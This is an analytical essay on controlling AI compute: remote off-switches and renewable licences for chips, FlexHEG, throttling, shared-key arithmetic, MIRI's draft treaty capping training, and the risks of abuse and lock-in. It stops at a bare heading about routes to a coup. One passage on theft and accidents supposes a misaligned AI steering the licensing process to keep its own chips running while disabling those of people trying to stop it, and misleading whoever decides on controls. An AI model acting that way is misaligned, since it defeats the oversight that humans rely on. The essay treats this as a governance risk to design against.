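In 2010 Britain was planning to replace its 47 million gas and electricity meters with new ones that suppliers could turn off remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, two computer scientists at Cambridge, responded with a paper called "Who Controls the off Switch?" Energy companies wanted the feature so that they could move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment tariffs without a court order, according to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper.

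The same feature could let an enemy cut off a country's electricity. The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010) quotes the paper's warning of a "strategic vulnerability" that a hostile government or terrorist group might exploit, and adds that a faulty software update could do similar damage. Anderson and Fuloria recommended a local override and shared control of the switch.

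An off-switch in an AI chip raises the same problems, but a full local override would make it useless, because the chip's owner may be the person the regulator needs to stop. Shared control therefore matters even more for chips than for meters.

### Licences that run out

An order to stop only works if it reaches the chip, so the main designs make the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version.

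1. The owner asks a regulator for a licence for a particular chip.
2. The regulator issues a small file that identifies the chip and says how much work it may do, for example 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. It then runs normally and counts down the cycles.
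4. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence.

A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second completes 10¹⁵ cycles in just under six days. The owner can carry the licence file to a chip with no internet connection, so researchers call the scheme "offline licensing". The scheme doesn't have to reveal what the chip is computing, though Petrie notes that a regulator could ask applicants for their purpose and location.

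The length of a licence determines how quickly a regulator can shut chips down. If licences last a week and their expiry dates are spread evenly over the week, a regulator who stops issuing them will shut down half the chips in three and a half days and all of them in seven. With three-month licences, some chips could keep running for three months. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about 39 days, so a developer could start and finish one after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Weekly licences would let the developer complete at most 18% of the run, but every owner would need the regulator's approval 52 times a year.

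Petrie estimated in 2024 that chipmakers could add the scheme to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar commercial programme, Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors. Customers without a licence miss only the extra functions, but under a scheme that Ansari describes, an AI chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months.

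### Thousands of small switches

Firmware licences may not withstand a skilled attack on the chip itself. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, which runs only while the block has permission.

When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authorising body, which returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block uses up its licensed allowance as it works and stops at zero. Since the chip's calculations depend on the small operations that all these blocks perform, the chip becomes useless without licences.

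Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, and an H100 has 80 billion. The share that 10,000 blocks would take up is therefore at most:

**10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the chip**

An H100 chip measures 814 square millimetres, so the blocks would cover about 4 square millimetres if their transistors were as densely packed as those on the rest of the chip.

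The blocks take up little space, but they need a great many licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The authorising body would have to issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and ten times as many if each chip had 10,000 blocks. At that volume, software would have to apply whatever policy officials set.

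### A processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, could permit some computations on a chip and block others. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that would monitor all data entering or leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" could confirm to an outsider that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or the model's design. It could also enforce a rule, for instance by blocking a run that exceeded the limit or requiring safety tests during training.

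If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and perhaps disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely. They would also publish the whole design for rival governments to inspect.

FlexHEG would come close to the privacy-preserving check that thedavidsj looked for but didn't find. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Better engineering also wouldn't reveal a user's intentions, because a chip may do the same calculations whether the user is looking for software security flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

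How much power FlexHEG gives governments depends on how they set it up. Devices that only verify claims can't switch anything off, and an owner can refuse to provide the information. Enforcing the same rules on every device gives power to whoever writes them, but makes it hard to single out one owner. If each device needs its own renewable licence, FlexHEG becomes an off-switch again.

Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting that power with a "bill of rights" for chip owners. Even without a current licence, a small cluster of chips could run anything, and a larger one could run programs the authorities had already approved as safe. This would restore part of the local override that Anderson and Fuloria wanted for meters, but it would be hard to build because nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction if the original rules contained a mistake.

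### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A shutdown also interrupts any harmless work on the same chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing the chip instead, by restricting its access to memory. Their four preferred methods include shrinking the cache (a fast store for data the chip uses often) and delaying the cache's responses.

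They tested the idea in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. A language model first reads the user's prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece, and the methods affected these two stages differently. Shrinking the cache slowed the reading but hardly affected the writing, while delaying the cache's replies slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading.

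After an 80% cut, a one-minute task takes five minutes. Slowing a system this much could be a sensible response to an uncertain warning, because a false alarm would do much less harm than with a full shutdown. But if the warning is correct, the dangerous system is still running, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to investigate. Ma and Forzani tested models in use, not in training, and they leave open how anyone would detect the danger and who would order the cut.

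### What exists so far

| Mechanism | Stage |
|---|---|
| Paid licences that unlock processor functions | Commercial product from Intel |
| Checks that a chip's firmware is genuine | Built into Nvidia's H100 |
| Renewable AI chip licences in firmware | Design published in 2024 |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuit design published in 2025 |
| FlexHEG | Overall design published in 2025; some components exist |
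| Slowing chips by restricting memory | Simulated in 2026 |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | No prototype as of April 2026 |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls fully, and another 4 years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If work began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Firmware licences could arrive sooner but would offer less protection. None of these designs is ready for an emergency in the next year or two.

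### Power over other people's chips

Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips can run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, therefore calls the keyholder the governing authority and treats who should hold the key as a basic question of trust.

An exporter normally can't recall a chip after selling it. But with renewable licences, a buyer's entire stock would depend on the exporter's continued approval. Suppose a country ran its hospitals, banks and tax office on imported chips with weekly licences. In a trade dispute, the exporting government could put pressure on that country just by threatening not to renew them.

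Ansari expects many states to find this kind of leverage unacceptable, and thinks their opposition is a bigger obstacle to remote shutdown than the engineering. The leverage could also encourage countries to make their own chips.

A government could use the same power at home. Officials might delay renewals for a developer that competes with a favoured company, or for a cloud provider that hosts an opposition newspaper. As with Britain's meters, the switch could remove a step at which a court might intervene. A regulator who wants to close a data centre today may have to send people to the site or persuade a power company to help, and the owner can challenge the decision in the meantime. If the regulator could instead let a licence lapse, the owner might have to win the case before the chips stopped working. Outsiders may not know whether the regulator refused the renewal or was slow to process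 it.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide regime based on FlexHEG would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that governments are unlikely to adopt one unless they come to see AI as no less dangerous than nuclear technology, in which case they would probably impose some form of oversight anyway. This is a fair point, since FlexHEG might be less intrusive than the alternative. It is less reassuring about what happens after the danger has passed, because the mechanism would still be in the chips.

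### Theft, accidents and misaligned AI

Somebody who stole the signing key could authorise chips that the regulator wanted to keep switched off. If the key were lost or destroyed, every chip that relied on it would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups protect against loss, but each extra copy must also be guarded against theft.

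A chip that needs a current licence to run will also stop if its renewal is late. If weekly licences expired evenly through the week and owners renewed at the last moment, a one-day failure of the licensing service would stop a seventh of all chips. At a site the size of Meta's Prometheus, that would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents. Owners could protect themselves by renewing several days early, but a deliberate shutdown would then take longer. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices.

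A misaligned AI system with influence over the licensing process could keep its own chips running while disabling the chips of people trying to stop it. The off-switch would then worsen the risk that its supporters most want to reduce. Automation increases this danger, since no official could review billions of licences a day. Ma and Forzani would put their controls in parts of the chip that software can't change, but a misaligned system could still try to mislead whoever decides when to use them.

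### The arithmetic of shared keys

Multi-party control requires several independent parties to agree before anyone can use a power. In his 2024 design, Petrie suggested that a chip could require signatures from several regulators, mainly to limit the damage from a stolen key. This also protects against a regulator who abuses their own key.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive shutdown and an 80% chance of supporting a necessary one. If one keyholder has sole control, the chance of abuse is 10% and the chance of failing to carry out a necessary shutdown is 20%.

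Now suppose that any three of the five can stop the chips, and that they decide independently. Abuse requires at least three abusive keyholders:

**10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%**

There are ten ways to choose three keyholders out of five, and five ways to choose four. If each keyholder has an 80% chance of supporting a necessary shutdown, the same calculation gives a 94.2% chance that at least three will support it, so the chance of failing to act falls from 20% to 5.8%. Both risks are lower than with a single keyholder, which makes this a risk-superior move.

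With renewable licences, keyholders stop a chip by refusing to sign. If the chip needs three signatures out of five, three refusals stop it, but if it needs all five, one refusal is enough.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Refusals needed to stop them | Chance of abusive shutdown | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
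| 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

A promise that "all five must agree" could therefore describe either end of the table. Requiring all five to agree to stop the chips almost eliminates abuse, but the switch then fails 67% of the time when it is needed. If all five must instead agree to keep the chips running, the switch almost always works, but there is a 41% chance of abuse.

These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. In reality they may depend on the same ally or receive the same faulty intelligence, and a crisis could put them all under pressure at once. Suppose that for some share of the time all five follow one dominant party, which is exactly as trustworthy as a single keyholder, and that they decide independently for the rest. The three-of-five rule then gives these results:

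| Share of the time the five act as one | Chance of abusive shutdown | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 12.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% |

Even at 20%, abuse is about three times as likely as it would be with full independence. Adding more keyholders wouldn't solve this, because the dominant party would still add two percentage points to the chance of abuse. Finding keyholders whom that party can't influence would be more useful.

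### Buterin's weekly signatures

In the essay *d/acc* (January 2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes that large-scale AI hardware require weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. He wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, but would turn to this only if making people legally liable for harm from AI were not enough.

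The same signatures would cover every device, so the three bodies could not practically keep one running without authorising the rest. Buterin thinks this would make exemptions for armies difficult. It would also prevent the most obvious kind of coercion, since nobody could use the brake to disable only a rival's chips. The weekly signature should discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops, because people would be annoyed at having to go online to get it.

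Any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign. With the probabilities from the previous example, the chance of an abusive shutdown would be 27% and the chance of failing to act 0.8%. The first figure is probably too high, because most governments behind such a body would lose their own computing power too. But a country with few AI chips would have less to lose, and could still threaten to block the signatures. The three bodies might also hesitate in a real emergency, since a shutdown would stop every ordinary service that relied on the same chips.

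The brake would take years to become effective, because older chips wouldn't have it. If the world's total compute doubled every year, all new AI chips had the mechanism and nobody retired the old ones, the mechanism would cover 90% of compute after about 3.3 years and 99% after about 6.6 years. Buterin also regards the brake as temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

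### Who could hold the keys

Petrie would not give keys to chipmakers, which might approve licences too readily to avoid bad publicity. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the keyholders to be major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing a key. They would require every keyholder to approve new rules for FlexHEG devices, so that no state could easily use the rules for its own political ends. To prevent a deadlock from shutting down everyone's chips, they would let fewer keyholders, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

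Each choice has a drawback. The keyholder most willing to take risks could block any new restriction, and a larger group would be slower to agree. If there were only three keyholders, two of them could refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in to their demands.

Five agencies of one government could each sign, but they would have little independence if the same leader could replace all their heads. Five allied governments would be somewhat better, though a powerful ally might be able to pressure them all. The United States and China would be much more independent, but they may not trust each other enough to share a switch. The practical details are also unsettled. O'Gara and colleagues list the design of multi-party licensing as a subject for further research, and Ansari notes that it is unclear what should happen when a keyholder doesn't respond.

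Identity checks on cloud customers would miss a reckless developer that owns its data centre, but an off-switch could stop it, even in the middle of a training run. This could greatly reduce the risk from misaligned AI. But if one government could disable chips selectively, it would gain so much power over companies and other countries that the switch looks worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is high and no shared arrangement is possible. A switch that covered all large data centres equally, with keys held by several independent parties, would be much safer, though it would require rivals to cooperate.

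O'Gara and colleagues favour research now because it would give governments tools they could later choose whether to use. That is a good reason to build and test prototypes, but a weaker one for putting dormant switches into millions of chips, because a future government could activate them for purposes that the people who installed them would never have accepted.

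## A worldwide cap on AI training

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would forbid large-scale AI training in every country but leave most other uses of chips legal. The researchers want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign, and suggest working up to the full agreement in stages.

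### What the treaty would forbid

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Needs prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
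| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring at those sites |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute that triggers California's reporting law. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the limit. At the rental price used earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.9 million, so the ban would stop well-funded start-ups as well as the largest companies. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for projects such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same compute.

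Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ on optimistic assumptions (low numerical precision and 50% utilisation), or 24 days and 6.7 years at the slower rate used earlier. The owner of a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the approval rule within a month, but would need years to break the ban.

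Each country would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips, though some with small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not establish what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

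Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any member could act, against countries inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that somebody was trying to build a superintelligence. Force would be a last resort, and an attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. But anyone who trained above the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence, so in principle a $2 million training run could expose a country to an air strike.

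### The power of the controller

thedavidsj argues that supporters of a slowdown often ignore the harm the method of slowing down could do when they weigh a large risk of catastrophe against a short wait for the benefits of AI. A regime controlling the world's compute would give power to whoever runs it, because it must be severe to work and every economy needs compute. thedavidsj thinks such a regime is especially dangerous at a time of "rapid democratic backsliding", when politicians are more likely to abuse it to make their own power permanent. The objection is limited to severe controls, and thedavidsj accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules.

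The treaty borrows heavily from nuclear inspections, so a lot depends on whether AI chips can be monitored like uranium. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. In reply, thedavidsj argues that nobody can guard chips this way without intruding on their users, but whether that is true depends on how closely inspectors would have to look.

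Very few private individuals own enough hardware for a 16-chip limit to affect them directly. But most people who use AI rely on somebody else's large cluster, and the treaty would require all of those clusters to be monitored. Inspectors would not necessarily have to read anyone's conversations. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so an operator could link the chips with slow cables and show that they were unsuitable for large-scale training. Checking cables is fairly close to guarding uranium. The treaty also lets inspectors ask operators to declare their computing jobs, and rerun some of them to check. That could reveal much more about customers, so the essayist's objection is strong here.

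No single party controls the treaty, which makes a world dictatorship less likely than the objection suggests. The United States and China would each have a veto, and neither would want the other to dominate. But the consensus rule also weakens the checks between them. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its spies. It could also block a finding that it had used force improperly.

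The veto protects people inside each country even less. Every government would have a register of the large clusters on its territory and the means to shut them down. If an American president used these powers against domestic opponents, China would have little reason to object as long as nobody broke the cap, and the United States would have little reason to object if China's government did the same.

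Leaving would be difficult too. The treaty has no end date. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and accept that other members might still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence. The United States or China could probably leave anyway, because nobody could easily make them hand over their chips, but a smaller country would have much less choice.

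### A few people with a superintelligence

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries "far greater" authoritarian risk. They argue that a private company, perhaps with help from government agencies, will probably build the first superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people would then control it. (The next section covers the evidence on who would hold power without a treaty.) A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could share or restrain that power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts some nuclear research, so the treaty would partly rely on existing powers.

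The cap's proponents have a good argument, which they do not fully develop, that it would make permanent dictatorship less likely. Past dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides or a rival state won a war. The fear of permanent dictatorship rests largely on the idea that very advanced AI could prevent all of these. A cap that worked would keep such AI from governments as well as companies, so a tyrant who came to power under it would lack the tools to rule forever.

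This protection depends on rulers obeying the cap themselves. A government that knows where all its country's chips are, and can give their owners orders, is also best placed to train a forbidden model in secret. Existing models would remain legal to run, and police could already use them to search huge numbers of private messages.

The reply also conflicts with MIRI's view of misalignment. People can use a superintelligence to seize power only if it obeys them. Suppose someone will build one on the present course, and whoever controls an obedient one would have a 50% chance of using it to take permanent power. The risk of human tyranny by this route is then 5% if the chance that the superintelligence obeys anyone is 10%, and 40% if that chance is 80%.

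The claim that the treaty lowers authoritarian risk is therefore most convincing to people who are fairly optimistic about alignment. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence, which should put them closer to the 5% figure. At that level they still have a very strong argument for the treaty, but it rests on the risk of extinction rather than dictatorship.

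### Decades of small risks

The halt could last for decades, and a small yearly chance of abuse adds up. If the treaty adds a chance *h* of lock-in each year, the total chance over *T* years is:

**1 − (1 − h)ᵀ**

| Added chance of lock-in per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18% | 33% |
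| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 33% | 55% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but at 1% a year, the cumulative risk under the treaty would reach the 5% in the pessimistic alignment example after about five years, and the 40% in the optimistic one after about 51. So "less risk than now" could hold for a short halt but not for a long one.

The treaty also postpones the question of who would control a superintelligence, and may not answer it. If the halt ended with the same few companies ready to resume, the risk they pose would add to any that had built up during the halt. Scher and colleagues would prefer to lift the restrictions only when there was, among other things, a globally monitored project to build the technology cautiously. That might reduce the later risk, although such a project would itself be tempting to seize.

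Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification. The risk might fall as courts and legislatures learned to supervise the regime. If algorithms kept improving, the regime would have to reach further into people's lives each year, and the risk would probably rise.

### A limit that has to shrink

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. The number of chips needed to do the job in a fixed time falls at the same rate. The time it takes to fall from *N* chips to *M* is:

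**Years = ln(N ÷ M) ÷ ln 3**

A fall from 16 chips to one would take 2.77 ÷ 1.10, or about two and a half years. By then, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to one chip to prevent the same models from being trained outside monitored sites.

A larger example shows the effect on inspections more clearly. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000 H100s today. The last column of the table is based on the treaty's notes about how hard clusters of each size are to find.

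| Years from now | H100s needed for the same model | Could the authorities find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Easily, from the building and its power use |
| 2.1 | 10,000 | Probably |
| 4.2 | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 6.3 | 100 | With difficulty |
| 8.0 | 16 | They would not be monitoring a cluster this small |
| 10.5 | 1 | Only by tracking individual chips |

An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI. At the same rate of progress, a home computer could therefore do the job one or two years after the last row. A treaty that began with inspections of data centres would have to extend to ordinary people's computers or be abandoned.

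Progress might also be faster. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the fall from 16 chips to one would take eight months, and the whole table would take less than three years. Averages can also hide sudden jumps. The treaty's commentary cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

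However, if algorithms improve threefold a year, it would take about 5.7 years before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as Grok 4. If models of that ability are safe enough, regulators could leave the treaty's limits unchanged for the first few years. The cap would probably also slow algorithmic progress. Neither point is enough to sustain a halt for decades. For the fall from 16 chips to one to take at least 20 years, algorithmic improvement would have to slow from a tripling each year to about 15% a year.

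### Watching researchers instead

This is why the treaty restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not enthusiastic about it here. But they prefer it to monitoring consumer computers, which might not work and which they consider morally undesirable.

The restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
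- ways to spread training over many small clusters, or otherwise to get round the compute limits
- better manufacturing techniques for AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs

Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. No member country could fund, host, teach or publish banned research, and each would set up an agency to track scientists in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

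This is a risk transfer in Graham and Wiener's terms. Surveillance that might have fallen on everyone with a computer falls instead on a much smaller group, whose size depends on whom the agencies decide to watch.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
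| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Monitoring 5,000 well-paid specialists would be a modest intrusion compared with nuclear secrecy. But new ideas can also come from graduate students, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative to current methods. A diligent agency would therefore have a reason to keep extending its monitoring further down the table.

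To enforce the restrictions on research, officials would also have to know what people are studying and telling each other, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit on chips have to find machines. The treaty would let the head of its technical staff change the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days without the council's approval if delay would be a security risk, so a project could become illegal overnight. An official could also accuse a troublesome scientist of banned research and justify withholding the evidence by saying it was too dangerous to publish, which courts would find hard to check.

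American nuclear law is a cautionary example. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. The courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

Research in countries outside the treaty could undo much of the benefit. In a post on this problem, MIRI accepts that better algorithms developed there could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects that to take many years. Its proposals include sabotaging prohibited research and threatening scientists with arrest if they move abroad to continue it. It also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, a much gentler way to keep them at home.

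Even complete control over human researchers might not be enough. The treaty's commentary assumed that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research themselves. That assumption is now more than a year old, and Barnett lists the race to automate such research among the trends that could make restraint impossible. If existing models can find better algorithms, officials would also have to monitor what people ask those models to do, which would make it hard to keep the treaty's promise to leave ordinary use alone.

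### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the general problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

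Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people and governments would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

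Bostrom argues that a strong global authority may be enough if only states can use a technology destructively, but that the world also needs extremely effective policing if any individual can. He imagines everyone wearing a device that sends sound and video for AI to analyse. The shrinking chip limit would move superintelligence from the first situation to the second. A few governments can prevent it by agreement while building it takes a giant data centre, but they would have to watch everybody once a home computer is enough.

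He does not recommend this surveillance system overall. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would prove it wrong. Even a system kept on standby would carry the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch it on. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties. He adds that a careful system built in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse one being built in a panic.

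Critics answer that faster invention may be safer, because new technologies also provide defences against old ones. Better vaccines, for example, could protect people from engineered diseases without anyone watching every laboratory. They also think a world government is a likely cause of catastrophe. States have committed many of the worst mass killings in history, often against their own citizens. A world government would have to stay in power for ever to keep preventing disasters, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back industries that might produce rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for its own use.

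The hope for defences is more convincing for pandemics than for superintelligence. Scientists can develop a vaccine after an outbreak starts, but if a misaligned system takes control, there may be nobody left who can respond. The criticism of world government applies more to universal surveillance than to MIRI's treaty, which leaves two rival powers in place and covers one technology. That criticism is still a serious problem for a treaty with no end date, because officials whose job is to prevent a future disaster can always say that the danger has not passed, and nobody can prove them wrong without taking the risk.

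A long halt also has a downside for people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for them. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His calculation leaves out the people who would be born later if humanity survived, and anyone who gives them much weight will accept a far longer delay.

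### The cost of waiting

Governments could avoid the treaty's dangers for now by waiting until the threat is clearer. Barnett, one of the treaty's four authors, argues that waiting could leave them with a choice between much harsher controls and none at all.

A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. While no catastrophically dangerous model exists, a government can therefore concentrate on the large clusters. Once one exists, the government has to watch everyone who might have a copy and enough chips to run it. Deleting the model would not end the need to watch, because no country can yet prove to a rival that it has destroyed every copy. Training normally leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

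People who fear surveillance have a reason to support an early cap. If governments are going to respond to dangerous AI eventually, they can do it less intrusively before anyone trains a dangerous model than afterwards. The argument is weaker if such models are a long way off, because an early cap would then bring years of extra intrusion for little benefit.

Barnett adds that nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return as it passes, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty applies to lock-in, because there may be no particular day on which a temporary authority becomes permanent. Citizens who wait for a clear sign may also wait too long.

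His immediate proposals fall well short of a halt. He wants governments to find existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, develop better monitoring and talk to each other. These steps would cost relatively little and keep the option of a cap open, but two of the details are more drastic than they sound. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they would rent from cloud companies instead. That would make inspections easier, but it would also strengthen the few firms that own the most chips. He would also let governments require new chips to prove their location to function, which would give whoever decides what counts as proof a way to shut the chips off.

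A worldwide cap, if it held, could reduce the risk from misaligned AI more than any of the milder controls, because it would cover companies that own their data centres as well as developers in every country. The case for it is strongest for a halt of a few years, while the limits can stay unchanged and enforcement can rely mostly on inspecting buildings. But Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough, though it might reduce the risk substantially, and each further year would probably require more control over researchers. Their treaty requires a review conference every three years but continues unless the council changes it or members leave. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would be harder to turn into a permanent regime, but either the United States or China could end the halt by refusing to renew.

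## Power and surveillance without new compute laws

Scher and colleagues think that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny than their treaty would. The case for or against any compute control depends on a similar comparison, because a control adds to entrenchment only if there would have been less without it. A critic who lists the ways officials could abuse an off-switch therefore still has to ask who would gain power over AI without a new law.

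Suppose, for illustration, that without new controls there is a 6% chance that people inside an AI company take lasting control of a country, and a 4% chance that the country's government makes itself impossible to remove. A licensing system that halves the first risk to 3% and doubles the second to 8% would raise the total from 10% to 11%. A critic who looked only at the government would see a rise of four percentage points rather than one. If the system still doubled the government risk but cut the company risk to 1%, the total would fall to 9%.

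A new government power can do harm even where surveillance is already extensive, because powers can combine. A government may gain more from being able to turn off its opponents' computers if it already reads their messages.

### Who owns the compute

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, but their budgets give a rough picture. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Those are roughly 30%, 28%, 23% and 20% of the four companies' combined total. The budgets also cover things other than chips, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the comparison leaves out smaller cloud companies and everyone outside the United States.

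All four companies are American. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China, counting smuggled chips, had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute.

The owner of a very large data centre decides who may rent it and who has to wait. The owner can also run many copies of a new model for its own purposes before anyone outside has seen the model. Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from bigger companies, so they depend on those companies' decisions.

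The owners' home government gains too. Washington can influence most of this compute without a chip register by pressuring a handful of firms. *Locked Down*, by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, describes the government and the leading developers as dependent on each other. In his account, the government needs the developers for its strategic lead and a rising stock market, and the developers will accept a good deal of official control to keep competing.

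### Three routes to a coup

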